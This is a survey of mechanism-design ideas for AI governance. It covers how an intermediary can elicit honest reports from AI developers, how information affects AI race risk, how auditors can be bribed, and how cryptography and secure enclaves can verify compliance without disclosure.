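Suppose the intermediary thinks a developer with a dangerous model gives a 0.65 probability to its rival also being above the threshold, but the developer actually gives 0.5. The developer will lie, because it expects to lose only 7 on the bet by lying and saves 10. Doubling the stakes to a win of 6 and a loss of 34 would keep such developers honest as long as their probability was at least 0.4. But if developers with harmless models give 0.25 instead of 0.15, the doubled stakes mean they expect to lose 4 on each honest report, and they may leave a voluntary scheme.

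Jesse Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* shows how different priors can in themselves be dangerous when developers deploy AI systems to act for them. Suppose one system threatens another, which doesn't know whether the threat is real. The target would lose 10 by giving in and 40 if the threat were carried out, so it gives in only if it thinks the threat is real with probability at least 0.25. The threatener believes the target's probability is 0.3 and commits to the threat, but the target's probability is really 0.2. The target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. With a common prior, the threatener would have known that the target would refuse and would not have made the threat.

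If the intermediary asks the parties for their beliefs and averages them, each party has a reason to misstate its own. In this example, the target would want to understate its probability. Clifton suggests that developers agree in advance on a formula for calculating a shared probability from data they can all see, at least for the most dangerous encounters. Miller and colleagues are more optimistic about asking for beliefs. In their scheme, raters can report their prior beliefs honestly because the central body uses each rater's beliefs only to score that rater. They recommend collecting these beliefs before the raters see the product. An AI intermediary could similarly ask each developer about its rivals before training begins, but it would have to avoid using the answers to decide whose models to delay.

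### Disagreement about the harm itself

A developer and a regulator may also disagree about how much harm an AI system will do, even when both have seen all the available evidence. This weakens a standard remedy, taxing a company by the amount of damage it causes to others. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025; revised 2026) studies a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator.

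In the model, the developer can release a system to everyone at once or to a limited group first, and can withdraw it later. Suppose a full release brings benefits of 100 per period, which the developer collects through the price, and the harm is either 0 or 240. The regulator thinks the two are equally likely and expects a harm of 120. The developer gives the high figure a probability of only 0.25 and expects 60. (These numbers are illustrative.)

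Under a tax that charges the developer for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to gain 40 from a full release in the first period. The regulator expects a loss of 20 and would prefer a small test that revealed the same information. The tax would work perfectly if they agreed on the risks. Because they disagree, the developer releases the system to everyone, and the regulator can only collect the tax afterwards.

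The regulator could instead charge the developer upfront for the harm the regulator expects. This would prevent the immediate full release, but the developer would still want to run too large a test, because it thinks the chance of good news is 75% and the regulator thinks it is 50%. To correct this, the charge would have to depend on the developer's beliefs. Developers would then pretend to be more pessimistic, because pessimists would pay less. The best tax per user that ignores individual beliefs is based on an average, so it is generally wrong for any particular developer.

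Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule avoids the problem. In the first stage, the regulator either allows a full release or limits the system to a beta test with a fixed number of users. In the second, it approves or withdraws the system depending on the results. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and so wants to test on at least as many users as the regulator allows.

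If κ is the number of users needed to be sure of learning something, a test with μ users succeeds with probability (μ/κ)^α, where α is less than 1, so the first users are the most informative. The best number of test users is

κ × min{(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), 1}

where N is the population and Λ is the value of the information divided by the expected cost of adding one more test user. The regulator calculates Λ from its own beliefs. If α is 0.5, doubling Λ makes the best test four times as large, up to the limit of κ.

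The rule is best by the regulator's own estimate of the harm. If the optimistic developer is right, the public loses benefits while it waits. The rule also assumes the developer can't rig the test, since the results are public and concern the system it will later sell. A developer could defeat the rule by submitting a weakened version. Beta testing, which the paper describes as a way to learn something neither side knows, is less useful for uncovering something the developer is hiding.

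Their case against taxes has limits too. A tax that confiscated a developer's revenue whenever it departed from the approved numbers would work as well as the two-stage rule, but it would effectively be the same rule. They also accept that charging for actual damage works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree on the risks, and courts can enforce payment. These charges fail if a developer can't pay for a disaster, even when everyone agrees on the risks, whereas the two-stage rule still works.

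### Working without a trusted prior

An intermediary that doesn't trust its prior can try to estimate it from earlier rounds. Miller and colleagues propose this for review sites, which can look at how past products were rated. An AI intermediary would need past pairs of models whose true types it knew, because old reports might have been false. If the true values of the beliefs were 0.37 and 0.27, it would need about 420 independent pairs to estimate the gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05. Frontier developers won't produce that many for years, and by then the older pairs may be of little use for predicting new models. Developers might also distort their current reports to influence later priors, unless the intermediary calculated each developer's terms only from audited cases or from other developers' reports.

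Some scoring methods need no prior from the intermediary. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) asks respondents for both an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Respondents then have no reason to shift their answers towards the consensus, even if they think they are in a minority. But the method relies on a large group of respondents who share a prior, and there are only a few frontier AI developers.

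Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, reward AI systems for how much information their answers share with each other. To measure this, they ask a language model whether two answers come from the same source, not which is better. When they altered answers to fool the evaluator, their measure still separated faithful answers from problematic ones with a score of 0.70 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Language models that judged quality directly scored 0.54 to 0.67. The method's guarantee relies on the fact that a system cannot increase the information it shares with another just by distorting its own answer. The guarantee can fail if the systems coordinate to add the same irrelevant material.

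The intermediary could use the same principle to pay two developers that report on many models. The measure is how often their reports match minus how often they would match by chance. With beliefs of 0.65 and 0.15, it is 0.21 if both are honest, 0.105 if one hides half of its dangerous models, and 0 if one always reports "below". With beliefs of 0.37 and 0.27, it is only 0.042 even if both are honest. The intermediary can calculate the measure from the reports alone, but it still has to guess how much to pay for a given score.

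The alternative is to use only schemes that work whatever developers believe about each other. In *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris show that in a broad class of settings, such a scheme must make honesty best for each party even if it knows everyone else's type. The bet on a rival's report fails this test, because a developer that knows its rival will report "below" can lie and be sure of collecting 3. Fixed audits pass, because the audit rate that keeps developers honest doesn't depend on the prior. But the intermediary has to audit 28 of every 100 developers, whereas a reliable cross-check would need no audits. A quota fails for a different reason, which is that it keeps causing errors if its rate is wrong.

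An intermediary may trust some of its beliefs and not others. Zhou (2025) studies a designer in this position, who judges each scheme by how well it does in the worst case consistent with the beliefs she trusts. An intermediary that trusted the figure of 0.3 but knew nothing about how developers' types were linked would have to allow for their being unrelated. In that case cross-checks would be worthless, so it would have to rely on audits.

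If the intermediary knows a little more, it can combine the bet with audits. Suppose it is confident that any developer with a dangerous model thinks its rival is above with a probability of at least 0.5. A liar then expects to lose at least 7 of the 10 it gains by lying on the original bet, and audits only have to take away the other 3. If a developer caught lying loses 50 in total and audits detect half of all lies, the intermediary can audit 12% of "below" reports (about 8 for every 100 developers) instead of 40%. But a developer that made its discovery in secret and puts the probability at 0.15 expects to lose nothing on the bet and only 3 from the audits, so it still gains 7 by lying.

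## What rivals do with information about each other's progress

An intermediary that collects reports from several developers learns who is ahead. Even the bets it uses to cross-check the reports can reveal this. A regulator would use this information to decide whom to delay, while a rival would use it to decide how fast to build and how many precautions to skip. The intermediary therefore needs to know whether the information will make rivals more or less careful. Models of technology races give different answers, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what rivals can do once they have the information.

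### When rivals choose how much care to take

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first powerful AI. Each developer is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow development, so a developer's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which everyone values at 0. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e measures enmity between developers. When e = 1, a developer considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

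Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as much care as this limit allows. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, its safety level is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%.

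If each developer knows only its own capability x, its safety level in equilibrium is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of developers. For two developers with e = 1, that is x/2. Three pairs show what difference it makes to tell them about each other:

| Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
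| 1.5 | 1.3 | 25% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 75% | 60% |

The news makes a close race much more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. The formulas in the paper give the average risk over all possible capabilities:

| | Developers know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Two developers, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
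| Two developers, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Five developers, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, which is true if developers start out not knowing even their own capabilities. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to that state, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. An intermediary can't make developers forget what they know about their own models, so it can only choose between the last two columns. Publishing capabilities raises the risk between bitter rivals when µ is 2 or 4, and lowers it between milder rivals when µ is 1. With five bitter rivals, publishing hardly changes the risk, because somebody is nearly always close behind the leader.

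The intermediary might try to announce only wide gaps, because developers race less when they know the gap is wide. But developers that knew this policy would take silence to mean a narrow gap, just as buyers drew conclusions from the apple seller's silence, and would cut their precautions.

### When luck also decides the winner

In Armstrong's race the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage is worth a large risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

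exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, an 88% chance if m is 10, and near certainty if m is 50. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. When luck matters more, the benefit of discovering that the rivals are far apart outweighs the harm of discovering that they are close.

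Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when builders have to search widely for an idea that works. On that view, an intermediary should be more reluctant to publish rankings if the next AI model is mainly a larger version of the last one. They also give an example in which not knowing about a rival's weakness was harmful. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

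A wide gap between rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Stafford in which a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. An intermediary that knows the gap but misjudges the hostility could therefore release information that increases the risk.

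Developers may be able to reduce their enmity themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model a pledge that the winner will donate a share τ of its profits to good causes. If developers consider such a donation d times as bad as a disaster, the pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). For example, if they pledge half the profits and d is 0.2, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.56. With two developers, µ = 2 and public capabilities, this reduces the risk of disaster from 0.42 to 0.25 and raises each developer's expected payoff from 0.29 to 0.49, even after the donation.

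The pledge binds developers only if all of them sign, so none risks giving up profits alone. Bova and colleagues also find that developers who know each other's capabilities are often willing to accept a wider range of pledges. Information that makes a race more dangerous might therefore also make developers more willing to sign an agreement that makes it safer.

### When rivals choose how fast to go

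Developers in these models choose their precautions once and can't respond to what their rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, two developers each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. A developer's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the leading developer's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both developers' profits can occur at any time, and the risk never falls as the leader gets further above the threshold.

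Racing means going at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, two developers level with the threshold both move at speed g and stay level with it, and a leader may pause to let safety or its rival catch up. A developer's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

In the simplest case, the risk above the threshold is a constant λ. If both developers race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face the risk λ. If a leader slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing, it gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival doesn't slow down in return. These two amounts are the boundaries between the possible outcomes:

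- If λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and developers that start level with the threshold cannot sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, including the endpoints, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is more than (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

These conditions apply to equilibria in which developers' speeds depend only on their current positions and the threshold. If the risk rises with distance, λ becomes an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the rising risk.

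With g = 0.4, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.6 and 1.2. At a risk of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.385 to each developer and racing is worth 0.345, relative to its starting profit. Both would prefer to pace, but both may race because neither can bring about pacing by slowing down alone. If faster safety research raises g to 0.6, the boundaries fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at a risk of 0.9.

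### How a hidden lead undermines restraint

All this assumes that each developer sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a developer keeps its model private for a time L before deploying it, and that the model creates profits and risk only once deployed. A developer that secretly switches from speed g to full speed builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. If L is 0.5 and g is 0.4, the lead is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap if both go at full speed.

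With constant risk, the formula for the value of cheating simplifies to

1/a − (1/a − 1/b) × exp(−aL)

where a = r − α + βg + λ, b = r − α + β + λ, and r is the discount rate. With the numbers above, a is 2.3 and b is 2.9. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and 0.406 if it notices after 0.5. Since pacing is worth 0.385, restraint fails with the longer lag. The longest lag that allows pacing depends heavily on the risk:

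| Risk above the threshold | Equilibria with no lag | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Racing | None |
| 0.7 | Both | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | Both | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | Both | 0.65 |
| 1.3 | Pacing | Any |

If the unit of time is a year, a risk of 0.9 means each developer has to learn about the other's hidden progress within three months. Proposition 4, the result behind the last column, also shows that racing remains a possible equilibrium with any positive lag, so better information can make restraint sustainable but can't guarantee it. If two equally advanced developers both race, neither can lower the risk by slowing down alone, because the other still advances the frontier.

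Fudenberg and Koh say that developers could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator (an outside body, such as METR, that tracks research inside the company). This would shorten or eliminate the lag before a rival learns of the progress, but only if the rival receives the news in time to act on it. An evaluator that reports only to the developer's board, or publishes its findings after release, leaves the lag unchanged.

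In the equilibrium that sustains pacing, a developer keeps to speed g as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival doing the same, and otherwise races. Each developer therefore needs to know only whether its rival has kept to that speed, so the evaluator could keep the rival's methods, test results and training data confidential. The evaluator's answer has to be accurate, though, because a false alarm would start the race the arrangement was meant to prevent.

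Faster news can also do harm. In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If news is very slow, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With faster news, each firm is tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When each firm has only moderate trust that its rival is rational, a small increase in the speed of news can make waiting attractive enough to eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early. A larger increase restores it. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, so an intermediary that reports quickly would also have to give the developers some reason to trust each other.

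### Why the models disagree

In Armstrong's model, a developer's capability is fixed before the race, and it can't respond to a rival's choice of precautions. If it learns that the race is close, it learns only that cutting corners is more likely to win. Two developers are most dangerous in this model when they are equally capable and know it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability results from decisions that a rival can respond to, so information lets each developer make its restraint depend on the other's. Cooperation in this model starts most naturally between equally capable developers.

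The prize also affects how rivals behave. In Armstrong's model, the winner takes everything at once, so the race ends before anyone can retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's, developers earn profits until a disaster occurs, so each has something to lose if its rival starts racing. Armstrong's assumptions would better describe a developer that expected its next AI model to put it permanently out of its rivals' reach.

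Rivals benefit most from prompt reports on whether each developer is keeping to an agreed pace. Rankings of who is ahead are riskier to release, especially between bitter rivals in a close and decisive race. Reports on pace can also reveal who is ahead, because a developer that knew the starting gap and regularly learned its rival's exact speed could work out the current gap. A yes-or-no report on whether the rival is keeping to the agreed pace reveals much less.

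### Disclosing only if the other side does

A developer may be willing to prove that it is keeping to the pace but fear what else an inspection would reveal. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate the problem with two countries close to war over territory. The first country doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. If it thinks this unlikely, it makes an offer that a strong country would reject in favor of war. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two locations is its weak point.

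Suppose the first country would gain 3 from a sneak attack on the right location and lose 5 from an attack on the wrong one. Without an inspection, it has an even chance of choosing correctly and would lose 1 on average, so it doesn't attack. An inspection would reveal the right location, and the country would then attack and gain 3. The second country therefore refuses to admit inspectors even if its army is strong, and the usual unravelling doesn't occur. Similarly, a developer that opened its training records to a rival could expose its research methods.

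In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a commitment device, such as a computer program, that examines the other side's device and then determines whether to disclose its owner's private facts and which action to take. The second country's device could admit inspectors only if the first country's device committed that country to offering a reasonable split and not attacking the weak point. If either side submits a different device, the other withholds its facts and punishes that side.

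A folk theorem shows that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. In one such theorem, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each player, whatever its private information, gets at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it and withheld their own private information. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the condition. The theorem assumes a common prior and a trustworthy source of shared randomness, but it doesn't require a mediator.

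An earlier theorem by Forges (2013), for devices that couldn't disclose facts, still required incentive compatibility, meaning that no party could gain by misreporting its type. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this requirement because their devices disclose a party's true type or nothing. A developer with a dangerous model might prefer the terms offered to a developer with a harmless one, but it can't get them by misreporting. It can only accept the terms for its true type or refuse and face punishment, so only a form of the participation constraint remains. In Myerson's example of a sale, the mediator had to block one useful trade in twelve to keep the parties honest. If both sides could verify each other's values under a binding price rule, every useful trade could go ahead.

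If each side promises to disclose only after the other does, neither ever will. The theorem avoids this circularity by having each device check which device the other side submitted, rather than wait to see what that device does. If the two devices are copies, they match and both disclose. But a rival would be punished as a cheat if its device behaved identically but was written differently.

DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct programs that simulate each other. To keep the simulations from continuing forever, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε at each step, and a shared random signal makes the copies do so together. The simulations then end with certainty, but a cheat can exploit the unconditional cooperation. It can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 11% of that payoff if ε is 0.05 and 2% if ε is 0.01.

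Each side also has to verify that the device it examined will control the other side's behaviour. Otherwise, a developer could submit a cooperative program, collect its rival's secrets and then ignore the program. Examining the code may also reveal the private facts before anyone has agreed to disclose them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies examine each other and report only what the devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. They accept that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and ability to commit that the theorem requires.

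### An intermediary that releases both files or neither

A human intermediary can provide part of this without any code, by collecting a file from each developer and releasing both files or neither. This removes the circularity, because neither developer has to go first or predict what the other will do. But the theorem assumes that disclosed facts are true. The intermediary has to check them, and a developer can still make a capable model look weak. A simple exchange also doesn't control what each side does with the other's file. In the war example, the first country could supply its own file, learn the weak point and attack.

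The intermediary can deal with that danger by releasing less information. If it inspected the second country's army and reported only that the army was strong, the first country could make a better offer without learning where to attack, and would not have to promise not to attack. But the second country would have to trust the intermediary with the location of its weak point. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme, it would have to trust the security of the devices instead.

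Rivals may not agree to exchange capability figures. In Armstrong's model, with two developers, e = 1 and µ = 2, no developer expects to gain from an exchange, whatever its own capability, and the exchange would raise the average risk. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, every developer expects to gain, and the exchange would lower the risk. In these two cases, developers would voluntarily exchange figures only where doing so made the race safer. This result depends on the model's assumption that a disaster would deprive developers of everything they could have won. Developers that expected the public to bear most of the damage might agree to a dangerous exchange.

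The two sides can supply different things. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The follower can still resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The bargain can therefore work where the leader couldn't credibly promise to pay the follower in cash, and it doesn't require perfect monitoring. But when the rewards for winning are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. An intermediary with information about both sides' progress could tell them whether the gap was in that range without revealing its exact size.

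## Can the intermediary be trusted, or replaced by cryptography and secure hardware

Most of the schemes described so far give an intermediary secrets that other people would pay for. It may know which developers have dangerous models, how far apart two rivals are, or which admissions never reached the rule-maker. It can leak those secrets, sell a favorable verdict to a developer it should be checking, or secretly break the rule it announced. Cryptography and secure hardware can prevent some of these failures, but they also require trust, usually in someone other than the intermediary.

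### Goethe's lawyer

The poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe wanted to learn how much a publisher valued one of his poems. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, by Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, recounts how he left a secret price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for a bid. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the publisher would get the poem and pay Goethe's price rather than the bid. Otherwise there would be no sale.

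Suppose, for illustration, that the price was 1,000 and the poem was worth 1,500 to the publisher. The publisher's bid determines whether he gets the poem but not what he pays, so he can do no better than bid 1,500. Goethe would then receive 1,000 and learn the true value. But the lawyer told him the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that. Goethe would still receive 1,000, but he would learn only that the poem was worth at least that much, not the true value he had set up the scheme to discover.

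### What it takes to keep an auditor honest

Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, set out the standard theory of how a supervisor can be bribed. In his model, an owner employs a worker and a supervisor, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof of how productive the worker could be. The supervisor can hide the proof but can't invent it. Since the worker would pay to keep it hidden, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much to reveal it.

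In the running example, a developer caught lying loses 50 from the delay and the fine, so it would pay an auditor up to 50 to hide the finding. Suppose auditors accept 20. If they detect one lie in five, lying costs a developer 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, while telling the truth costs 10, so developers with dangerous models lie. If the auditor's overseer pays the auditor 50 for each lie it proves, no developer can gain by outbidding the overseer. Developers then tell the truth, and the overseer never has to pay.

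A smaller reward is enough if accepting bribes is risky. An auditor that might lose its licence may value a secret payment of 50 at only 20, so a reward of 20 would be enough. But the reward has to rise with the fine. Raising the fine from 40 to 190 lets the intermediary audit less often, but it also raises the largest bribe a liar would pay from 50 to 200.

If the auditor can invent evidence, the reward lets it profit by misreading an innocent developer's logs, or by threatening to. Honest mistakes also cost the overseer money. If everyone is truthful and 5% of audits wrongly condemn a harmless developer, the 280 audits for every 1,000 developers produce 14 false findings, and the overseer pays 700 in rewards for them. It is safer to reward findings that an auditor can't fake, such as a supervised demonstration that a model can carry out an attack. An auditor that depends on fees from the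 companies it audits has a reason to please them even without a bribe.

### Rules that nobody else can check

An intermediary may break its own rule without leaking anything or taking a bribe. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies the equivalent problem for an auctioneer. In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60. But the auctioneer can claim that the second-highest bid was 99, and the winner can't tell that this is false because he sees only his own bid and the price.

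Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in ways the bidders wouldn't notice. An auction in which winners pay their own bids is credible because inventing other bids doesn't raise the price. However, it gives bidders a reason to bid less than their true value. Under their assumptions, no revenue-maximising auction with a single round of sealed bids can be credible and also make honest bidding the best strategy whatever others do. An open auction with rising prices can do both, but it takes more rounds.

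The lottery that passed one admission in five to the rule-maker is not credible in this sense. A developer whose admission is passed on can't tell whether the lottery or the intermediary chose it. An intermediary under pressure could pass on two or three in five, and developers would notice only if they told each other their outcomes. They probably wouldn't, because they are competitors with dangerous models to hide.

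### Adding up figures that nobody sees

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer's training compute was below a limit. A human auditor could read the bills and answer yes or no, but would learn the exact amount. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate an answer from their private data without showing the data to anyone.

Suppose the developer bought 1, 2 and 0 units from three cloud companies. Each company splits its figure into three numbers that look random but add up to the figure, ignoring the hundreds. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other two companies.

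| | Piece for company A | Piece for company B | Piece for company C | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's sales | 61 | 18 | 22 | 1 |
| Company B's sales | 40 | 33 | 29 | 2 |
| Company C's sales | 7 | 90 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum, ignoring hundreds | 8 | 41 | 54 | 3 |

Each company publishes only the sum of its column. The three sums add up to 103, so the total is 3. The published total can reveal a company's sales even though the pieces don't. If A and C share their sales figures, they can subtract them from 3 and learn that B sold 2 units. The companies can avoid this by keeping the total hidden while they compare it with the limit, and revealing only the answer, "below".

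A garbled circuit is one way to make such a comparison. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for two parties. One party writes the calculation as a network of simple logical steps and encrypts every step. The other obtains the keys that match its own data, without revealing the data, and works through the encrypted steps to the result. The computation required grows with the number of steps, so comparing two numbers takes little, but running a large AI model takes a very large amount.

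Even a single yes or no answer reveals something about a secret limit. A developer told that its 3 units are below the limit learns that the limit is more than 3. If it could repeat the query with any figure, it could find the limit among a million possible values in 20 queries. The parties therefore have to agree on the number of queries as well as the calculation.

### Proving a fact about a hidden number

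If the limit is public, the developer can answer the query alone with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the regulator that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Canetti and colleagues describe a method for prices that also works for compute. The developer first commits to its compute figure, which in this example is 3, or 011 in binary. The developer and the regulator both know two large numbers, g and h. For each binary digit, the developer picks a secret random exponent, raises g to that exponent if the digit is 0 or h if it is 1, divides the result by a huge prime number, and publishes only the remainder.

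A random power of g looks like a random power of h, so the published numbers hide the digits. To change a digit later, the developer would need one exponent for g and another for h that give the same published number, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair.

If the figure is between 0 and 7, only 6 (110) and 7 (111) break the rule, and only they have 1 as both of their first two binary digits. The developer therefore only has to prove that at least one of the figure's first two digits is 0. To do this, it answers a random challenge from the regulator. It could not reliably answer without knowing how to write one of the first two published numbers as a power of g, and the answer doesn't show which one. The regulator learns that the figure is at most 5, but not its exact value.

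Canetti and colleagues designed the method to keep a rule secret while proving that the rule rewards honesty. In one of their examples, a seller sets two hidden prices, one for a half chance of getting an object and one for the remaining half chance. A buyer gets each half chance only if half his reported value is at least its price, and he must qualify for the first to get the second. If the prices are 40 and 20, a buyer who values the object at 70 gets nothing by telling the truth, since 35 is less than 40. If he claims to value it at 80, he gets the object for 60, a gain of 10. If the prices are 20 and 40, telling the truth gets him a half chance for 20, a gain of 15, while the same lie gains him 10. Honesty is best for every buyer exactly when the first price is no higher than the second, and the seller can prove that the prices meet this condition without revealing either one.

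An intermediary could similarly commit to an audit rate and prove that it is at least 40%, the rate at which telling the truth becomes the developer's better option in the running example, without revealing the rate itself. It could also let the developer check its lottery. Before hearing from the developer, the intermediary would commit to a number from 0 to 4. The developer would then name its own number from 0 to 4, and the intermediary would pass on the admission only if the sum was 0 or 5. As long as at least one of them chose at random, the chance of passing it on would be exactly one in five. The developer could verify the result, but the intermediary could still privately give the developer's name to the rule-maker.

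The paper's general theorem covers any rule, and the proofs for simple prices can run on a smartwatch. But the theorem assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard and that nobody has enormous computing power, and it allows a very small chance of error. A working quantum computer would break the version described here, though alternatives exist. Canetti and colleagues suggest that a reputable firm write the software and independent experts check the code, as with web browsers. The firm would never see the secrets, but a mistake in its code could expose them.

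### Sealed hardware that can forget

An enclave, which is a sealed part of a processor, answers the compute query by running an ordinary program on the developer's logs. The processor calculates a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It then uses a secret key to sign the hash together with a random number that the regulator has just chosen. The random number shows that the signature is new. This process, called attestation, shows the regulator that the agreed program ran on a genuine chip.

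| Method | What the regulator learns | What the developer learns | Who else sees the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human auditor | Whether it is below the limit | The verdict | The auditor |
| Joint computation by cloud companies | Whether it is below the limit | The verdict | Nobody, if the companies don't collude |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That it is below the limit, if the developer supplies a proof | Nothing new | Nobody |
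| Enclave | Whether it is below the limit, and which program ran | The same | Nobody, if the hardware is sound |

An enclave can also delete what it has read. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) illustrates why this is valuable with a spy who wants to sell a list of names. The buyer won't pay before seeing the list, and has no need to pay afterwards. The spy can safely show the list to the buyer's AI agent inside an enclave that erases the agent's memory unless the buyer pays. Schlegel and Sun also note that compliance and leaks remain a problem for "NDAI agreements", the non-disclosure agreements that Stephenson and colleagues (2025) propose for parties that deal through AI agents.

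A developer could use the same arrangement to show a research method to an evaluator's agent. In the earlier example, a later burden of 20 raised the share of lies the intermediary had to catch from 20% to 43%. If the enclave deleted the method, and the rule-maker couldn't impose the burden without knowing the method, the share would fall back to 20%. But the regulator would still know that it had delayed the model, and if the verdict alone is enough to justify the burden, deleting the details doesn't help.

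### A working system and its cost

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a system that answers questions about private documents inside an enclave. They used an Intel processor, a single Nvidia H100 chip and three open AI models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, several parties asked questions about a document that its owner wouldn't show them. In another, the model found the categories that several private lists had in common.

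The system signs hashes of the model, the private data, the instructions and the answer. Anyone with the right hashes can confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer from particular data. To save time, the hardware can produce one signature that covers many parties. With four parties, for example, the system hashes each party's question and answer, combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the two results and signs only the final hash. To check that the signature covers its own answer, party 3 needs only party 4's hash and the combined hash of parties 1 and 2.

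Speed is the main argument for hardware over cryptography. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which enclaves slow AI models by less than 7%. They also cite reports that cryptographic methods take hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). At 200 seconds per token, a 200-token answer would take about 11 hours. The compute query avoids this delay because it needs no AI model, but a question such as "do these notes describe a dangerous method?" does need one.

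An enclave keeps outsiders from reading its memory, but the model can still reveal a secret in its answer. Duddu and He therefore trained the models to resist questions designed to extract private details, and added another model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. The time taken to produce an answer can also reveal its length, so they padded every answer to a fixed number of tokens. They report negligible leakage and a drop of less than 6 percentage points in scores on general tests.

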